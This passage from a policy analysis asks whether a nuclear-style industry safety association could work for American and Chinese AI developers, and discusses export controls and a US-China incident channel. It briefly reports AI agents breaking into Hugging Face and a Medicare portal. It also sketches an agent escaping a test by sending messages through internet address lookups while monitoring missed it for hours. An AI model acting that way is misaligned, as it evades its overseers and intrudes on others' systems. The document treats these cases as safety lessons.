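- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Most of this is work for a regulator like the NRC rather than an association like INPO. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, says "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

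The other companies asked for different things that day. In an essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they relied on shared standards and did not ask for a law. Diario TI points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

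These calls weaken one part of the comparison with nuclear power. The threat of stricter regulation gave American utilities a reason to make INPO work, but it gives no such reason to a company that wants stricter regulation. Such a company may even prefer a weak association, because a strong one would give Congress an excuse to do nothing. The threat could still motivate developers that oppose regulation, but they are also the least likely to believe that Congress will act.

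Anthropic has made some sacrifices to back its words. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, moved over 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and related work, and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on its successor. But Anthropic can reverse any of these decisions, and competitors cannot inspect them. RAND, an American research organisation that studied seven security compliance regimes, including the nuclear industry's, says competitive pressure raises questions about whether AI companies' voluntary security commitments are adequate.

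### Which functions transfer

The premises hold to different degrees, so some functions of the older associations would be much easier to copy than others.

| Function | How well it transfers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Warning other developers about incidents and threats | Readily | Fear that governments or courts will use the reports |
| Reviewing management, monitoring and security | Fairly readily | Finding qualified reviewers whom every member trusts |
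| Comparing members in private | Partly | Reviewers could give grades, but few numbers are comparable |
| Helping the weakest member | Partly | The help may make a competitor faster as well as safer |
| Reviewing how a developer trains its models | Poorly | Trade secrets |
| Giving a public mark of safety | Poorly at present | No agreed standard, and models change quickly |
| Covering everyone who can cause a serious accident | Poorly | Open-weight models and developers that refuse to join |
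| Stopping a developer that ignores its peers | Not without a law | An association cannot close a company |

The table's order roughly follows Victor's distinction between regulation that helps firms and governments learn about new risks and regulation that restricts what firms may do and punishes those that disobey. He thinks INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning. The functions at the top of the table mostly involve learning, and developers could start on them without waiting for Congress.

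Bhardwaj puts more emphasis on the state's role. He wants developers to evaluate one another's models and share safety information, but argues in Live Science that private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. INPO's history supports his argument when a firm refuses to listen, because Peach Bottom kept running until the NRC closed it. It offers less support when it comes to sharing warnings, because firms have their own reasons to read them. For example, a developer does not need a regulator to make it fix a weakness that could let hackers steal its most valuable model.

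A public mark could become practical sooner if an association certified developers instead of models, much as IATA registers airlines rather than individual flights. A developer may release several models in a year, but its procedures for testing, monitoring and shutting them down should change more slowly. The mark would show customers that a developer had sound procedures, but not that its latest model was safe.

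## Chinese AI developers and an international safety association

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, argued that AI accidents are most likely to happen in China. Ding and Li answer that people once expected the same of Chinese nuclear power and aviation, but both industries later achieved good safety records.

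### Where an accident is most likely

Drexel and Kelley begin with Chernobyl, which they blame on a flawed reactor, operator mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling". The comparison implies that a government that suppresses bad news would also handle an AI accident badly. China's silence about the China Eastern crash is some evidence for this.

Ding and Li's examples show that an authoritarian state can run a dangerous industry safely, but not that it will do so from the start. Chinese airlines still had high crash rates in the late 1990s, so a prediction in 1990 that they would have more than their share of accidents would probably have been right for most of the decade. Both sides could be right about AI, with accidents in China likely over the next few years and rare later on.

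Chinese nuclear operators and airlines could also learn from foreign colleagues with decades of experience. American AI developers have less to teach their Chinese counterparts because they are still finding out how their own agents fail.

The incidents of 2026 do not support Drexel and Kelley's argument, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. But American models may be more capable, and Chinese companies may disclose less. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Misuse by attackers is a different problem from a developer losing control of its own agents.

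The two views support opposite policies. The subheading of Joe's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, a newsletter post, suggests that restricting China's supply of chips may make an AI disaster less likely. Fewer chips would limit what Chinese developers can build, but would not help them learn to test or monitor it. Ding and Li's cases suggest that contact with foreign colleagues can help with that. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, that industry associations did much of the important work on nuclear and aviation safety, although people often assume that great powers cooperate mainly through their governments.

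### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is part of a state research academy, so unlike WANO, it is not purely an association of firms.

Each company promised to put a named leader in charge of safety, have experts try to break its models before release, protect its data and computer systems, and tell the public about its safety measures and its models' limitations. It also promised to take "appropriate safety measures" when releasing open-source models and to study risks such as agents that people cannot control.

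These commitments resemble those from the Seoul summit but leave out the most demanding one, the promise not to proceed with a model that is too risky. Signatories to the Chinese text commit to defining "realistic" risk baselines, but not to stopping if a model exceeds them. They also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", which in practice makes no one in particular responsible for checking that they comply.

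The companies renewed the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Zhipu and the other Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled those either, although compliance was also patchy in other countries.

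The renewal took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in February 2025. Despite its name, CnAISDA is a network of universities and research institutes, not of developers. Its influential leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But in 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, so it could not have sent a review team to DeepSeek even if DeepSeek had agreed. AI Frontiers found that it served mainly to represent China in discussions abroad.

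One of CnAISDA's members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, does test models. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to evaluate both Chinese and foreign models. It ran the tests with Inspect, software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Chinese and Western evaluators can therefore already use the same tools, which would make it easier to compare developers in different countries.

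China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to APP's *Can China’s Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*. The organization's members are governments, so it is closer to ICAO than to WANO. China's announcements in Shanghai that week were mostly about spreading AI and included 5,000 training places for developing countries.

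| | Who takes part | What it asks of developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Industry Alliance commitments | 17 Chinese companies at first | Safety teams, tests before release, public information | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, some of them Chinese | A published framework, and no model above the company's own risk limit | Nobody named |
| CnAISDA | Chinese universities and research institutes | The alliance's commitments, slightly expanded | Nobody named |
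| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 governments at its founding | Nothing directly | No inspections announced |

The Chinese government has expressed support for international governance for years. MIRI, an American research institute, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including a call for the United Nations to discuss an institution to govern AI. These statements make it easier for a Chinese company to join an international body without defying its government, but the government gave up little by making them.

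Huawei has gone further than signing a promise by having the Swiss firm SGS audit how it manages AI. In March 2026 it obtained a certificate covering nearly 100 sites under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Like ISO 14001 in environmental management, the standard does not establish whether a particular product is dangerous, but Huawei's certification shows that a large Chinese developer will let a foreign auditor in if it gets something useful in return.

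### Why Chinese firms are missing from the American bodies

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or has signed the White House accord. Reports about the planned Standards Authority name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and do not mention an invitation to a Chinese developer.

Even without political tension, Chinese companies that have not kept their Seoul promises would probably fail to meet the Forum's entry conditions.

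The Standards Authority could affect Chinese developers without admitting them as members. If the United States made the Authority's tests compulsory, as Hassabis proposed, a Chinese company would have to submit its model to a body run by its American competitors before offering it to American customers. China would probably see this as a trade barrier.

### Applying the WANO model

An association modelled on WANO would need all the important developers as members, and many of them are Chinese. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that seven or eight of the top 20 models on LMArena, a website where users vote on models' answers, came from China in September 2026. Chinese models also handled about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The OpenRouter figure exaggerates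 Chinese models' share of the whole market, because large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a serious accident with a Chinese model would clearly affect people outside China.

To get all the developers to join, the association would have to ask for little at first. A new member might only have to report serious incidents, accept a review within two years and name an executive who can stop a training run. It could publish a safety framework later, with help from members that already have one. Critics would say that such an association lets careless companies benefit from its good reputation. WANO partly avoids this problem by not giving its members a public mark of quality.

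Comparing members in private would matter even more than it does for nuclear operators. If the association published a ranking with three Chinese companies at the bottom, American officials would cite it to justify more restrictions, and those companies would leave. If an American company came last, Beijing could do the same. But chief executives might not trust one another to keep the grades secret from their governments.

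Helping the weakest member would be the hardest part, but members could start with advice that does little to make a model more capable, such as how to investigate an alert at night or how to stop an agent from reaching the internet.

### Whether companies share a reputation across borders

This plan assumes that American developers would suffer from a Chinese accident, as German nuclear operators did from Fukushima. The evidence for this in AI so far comes from Australia, which plans safeguards for every frontier company, not just OpenAI.

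But a Chinese accident might benefit some American developers. Bessent says American labs' technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way could respond to an accident in China by giving its own companies more support, and customers might switch to American models. China's government could likewise use an American accident to promote Chinese models. In that case, a developer's reputation would depend mainly on the conduct of other developers in its own country, and it would have less reason to help foreign competitors.

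The public's reaction would probably depend on the accident. If a Chinese chatbot leaked its users' private messages, people could easily blame the company that made it. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in several countries, voters might want limits on every company's agents. The case for a joint association is therefore strongest for the most serious accidents.

### Export controls and fear of espionage

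American law could make it hard for even willing companies to work together. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid other contact, but AI Frontiers points out that the boundary is unclear in a technical field like AI.

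Suppose an Anthropic engineer tells a meeting that includes a researcher from the Beijing academy how the company detects agents that exceed their instructions. If the explanation counts as a transfer of technology, Anthropic has broken the law. Its lawyers would probably tell the engineer not to attend. The bill that Senators Banks and Schiff support would not solve this, because it concerns competition law. Nuclear operators have a milder version of the same problem, since export controls have reduced what INPO can share with WANO.

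The restrictions have since tightened. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule could also hinder safety work. If an association tested models at a shared computing centre in the United States, its Chinese members might not be allowed to use the centre.

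Each side also has reason to suspect that the other wants its secrets. Huxiu reports that in September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. An American developer that believes the accusation will hesitate to tell those companies about a jailbreak, because they could use it to extract more from its model. It could fix the weakness before sharing the details, but the Chinese companies' models would remain exposed in the meantime.

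In November Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Amid such suspicion, an American developer seems very unlikely to accept a reviewer on loan from Alibaba, or Alibaba to accept one from Google.

The fear that safety help also improves capabilities is partly reasonable. If help from abroad halves a company's accidents per million tasks, but the company then gives its agents three times as many tasks, it will have 50 percent more accidents than before. The association could reduce this risk by helping only companies that have agreed to limits on how they use their agents, but it would have no way to enforce those limits.

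### The Chinese state and open-weight models

State control did not stop WANO or IATA from working with Chinese firms, and in nuclear power it probably helped, because the regulator turned foreign practices into legal duties. China already regulates AI in some areas. Since September 2025, for example, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video. A regulator that can enforce this rule could also require developers to act on reviewers' advice, whereas the American federal government has no comparable law to use against a developer.

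However, foreign reviewers might worry that whatever they told a Chinese company would reach China's security services. American developers work with their own government too, so Chinese companies could have the same worry about them. WANO faces less of this problem because advice on running a power station has little military use.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders don't need the company's permission, or a visit to its offices, to test whether a released model will help someone make a weapon. A reviewer's visit would be more useful for learning whether the company had tested the model properly and who could stop its release. The best time to visit would be before the release, but that is also when the company most wants to keep the model secret.

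### Paired national associations

If companies will not admit reviewers from foreign competitors, the United States and China could each have their own association. Each association would review its own country's developers, using criteria the two had agreed on. WANO's regional centres offer a precedent. The associations could exchange review methods and industry averages without sharing their members' secrets.

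Separate American and Chinese associations would avoid most of the problems with espionage, but developers in each country would have little way to tell whether the other's reviews were strict. WANO had trouble keeping even its own regional centres consistent. Each AI association could let an observer from the other country attend some reviews, perhaps at companies that volunteer.

Neither country has a suitable partner to offer yet. The Frontier Model Forum does not inspect its members, and CnAISDA had no staff to do so. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could supply technical knowledge, but it develops AI itself, so companies might see it as a competitor.

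### Exchanging incident reports

Developers could exchange incident reports without any inspections. In a useful report, a developer might say that an agent had escaped from a test by sending messages through a system that looks up internet addresses, that the company's monitoring had missed the escape for six hours, and that other developers should check whether their tests leave the same route open. The developer would not need to describe the model or its training.

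Developers could avoid much of the legal risk by publishing the reports, because American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. But they would have to delay publishing each report until companies had fixed the weakness it described, so the most urgent warnings would still have to be sent privately. Companies would also leave out embarrassing details, such as a warning from their own staff that they had ignored, which can be what other companies most need to know.

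This exchange would need less trust than peer review, and each company could judge the reports by whether they helped it find faults in its own systems. But without reviewers, other companies could not tell whether a developer that reported no incidents had none or had failed to notice them.

### The channel between the two governments

The American and Chinese governments have begun setting up their own arrangement. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first discussion of AI in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House version mentions "super intelligence".

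| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25–26 September | The governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| 8 October | China's foreign ministry, asked when the dialogue will first meet, refers the question to another department |
| 10 November | Bessent says the two sides expect to exchange methods for testing models before release |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
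| 27 November | Date set for the next round of the dialogue |

The Shenzhen meeting added little that would help developers. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no new arrangement. Trump said minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this.

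The incident channel may suit military emergencies better than the ordinary failures that WANO studies. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in the spring an AI chatbot wrongly told American analysts that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the report was false. A direct line could help prevent a conflict in such a case, but neither government has said that this episode led to the channel.

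A report of an accident at an AI company has to go through several steps in this channel. The developer has to notice the incident and tell its government, which has to decide that it is serious enough to pass on. The other government then has to warn its own developers. News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach even the government whose system OpenAI's agent had entered. Huxiu also reported in September that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat. If each government decides for itself, either can stay silent about an embarrassing incident.

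*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular reports of minor incidents would help, because officials would learn whom to call and how to interpret the other side's messages. The companies would have to supply most of the reports, since they see these incidents first.

The governments could also make it easier for companies to cooperate. They could publish a list of safety information that developers may share across the border, such as incident reports and methods for monitoring agents, and say that sharing it will not break export rules. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but such a list would allow companies to share information without requiring them to.
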